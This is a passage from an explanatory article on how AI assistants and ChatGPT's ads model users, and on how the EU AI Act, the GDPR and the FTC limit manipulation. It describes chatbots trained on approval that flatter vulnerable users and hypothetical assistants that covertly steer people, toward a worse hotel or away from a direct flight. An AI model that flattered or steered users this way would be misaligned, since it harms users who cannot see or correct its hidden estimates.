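|---|---|---|---|
| What it infers | Activities, habits, moods and plans | Preferences, goals and personal facts | Present intent and, with personalisation on, lasting interests |
| Whose benefit it maximises | The user's, as a language model estimates it | The user's, according to OpenAI | A mixture of relevance to the user and advertisers' bids |
| Whether it counts on changing the user | No | Not by design, though training on approval can create a reason to | Yes, since advertisers pay to influence purchases |
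| What the user can see and adjust | Every proposition | Saved memories and a summary, but no latent estimates | Ad history, topics, a reason for each ad, and switches for personalisation |

ChatGPT's ads have better controls than its replies in one respect, because users can ask why they are seeing a particular ad. People on the free plan can also refuse ads altogether, but they then get fewer messages and lose some features.

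### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Companies may not offer or use a system that influences people without their awareness, or through purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if it distorts their behaviour by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

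Both bans cover a system's effects as well as its objective, so an operator who meant no harm can still violate them. This matters for chatbots that learn from approval ratings to flatter vulnerable users. The word "purposefully" leaves some doubt about techniques that a model picked up by accident, and courts have not yet settled the question.

Both bans are limited mainly by requiring significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. A chatbot that encouraged a pharmacist to steal medication would probably meet that threshold, but one that steered people to a slightly worse hotel would not, although it might cost millions of people a little money each. The Act counts harm to groups and harm that builds up over time, so a regulator could try to add up the small losses. But its preamble states that lawful advertising is not in itself a manipulative practice. The Act's short list of vulnerabilities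 also omits loneliness and gullibility, as well as traits such as a liking for red that a chatbot might target.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the user model itself rather than its effects. People can demand a copy of their personal data, have errors corrected and, in many cases, have the data erased. They can also refuse direct marketing, including profiling for it, and the company must then stop. Personal data includes inferences as well as facts. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, and an assistant's note that a user fears failure is a similar kind of judgment. The rules seem to have some effect, since OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, though it gives no reason.

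These rights work much better for records than for latent user models. A person can ask for a list of memories, but the estimate that kept the imaginary traveller from getting a direct flight exists only while the model is computing a reply. There is no file to send or correct, and it is unclear how anyone would exercise a right to erase the estimate.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could act against OpenAI if the company broke its public promises about ads. It would have less basis to act against a company that had promised nothing. Facebook settled with the commission in 2011 over its privacy promises, but according to Digiday, the settlement did not prevent the misuse of data on up to 87 million people.

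None of these laws makes an operator disclose the utilities behind a personalised suggestion. The GDPR requires companies to state the purposes for which they use personal data, but the operator of either version of the spreadsheet assistant could truthfully say the purpose is to offer timely help.
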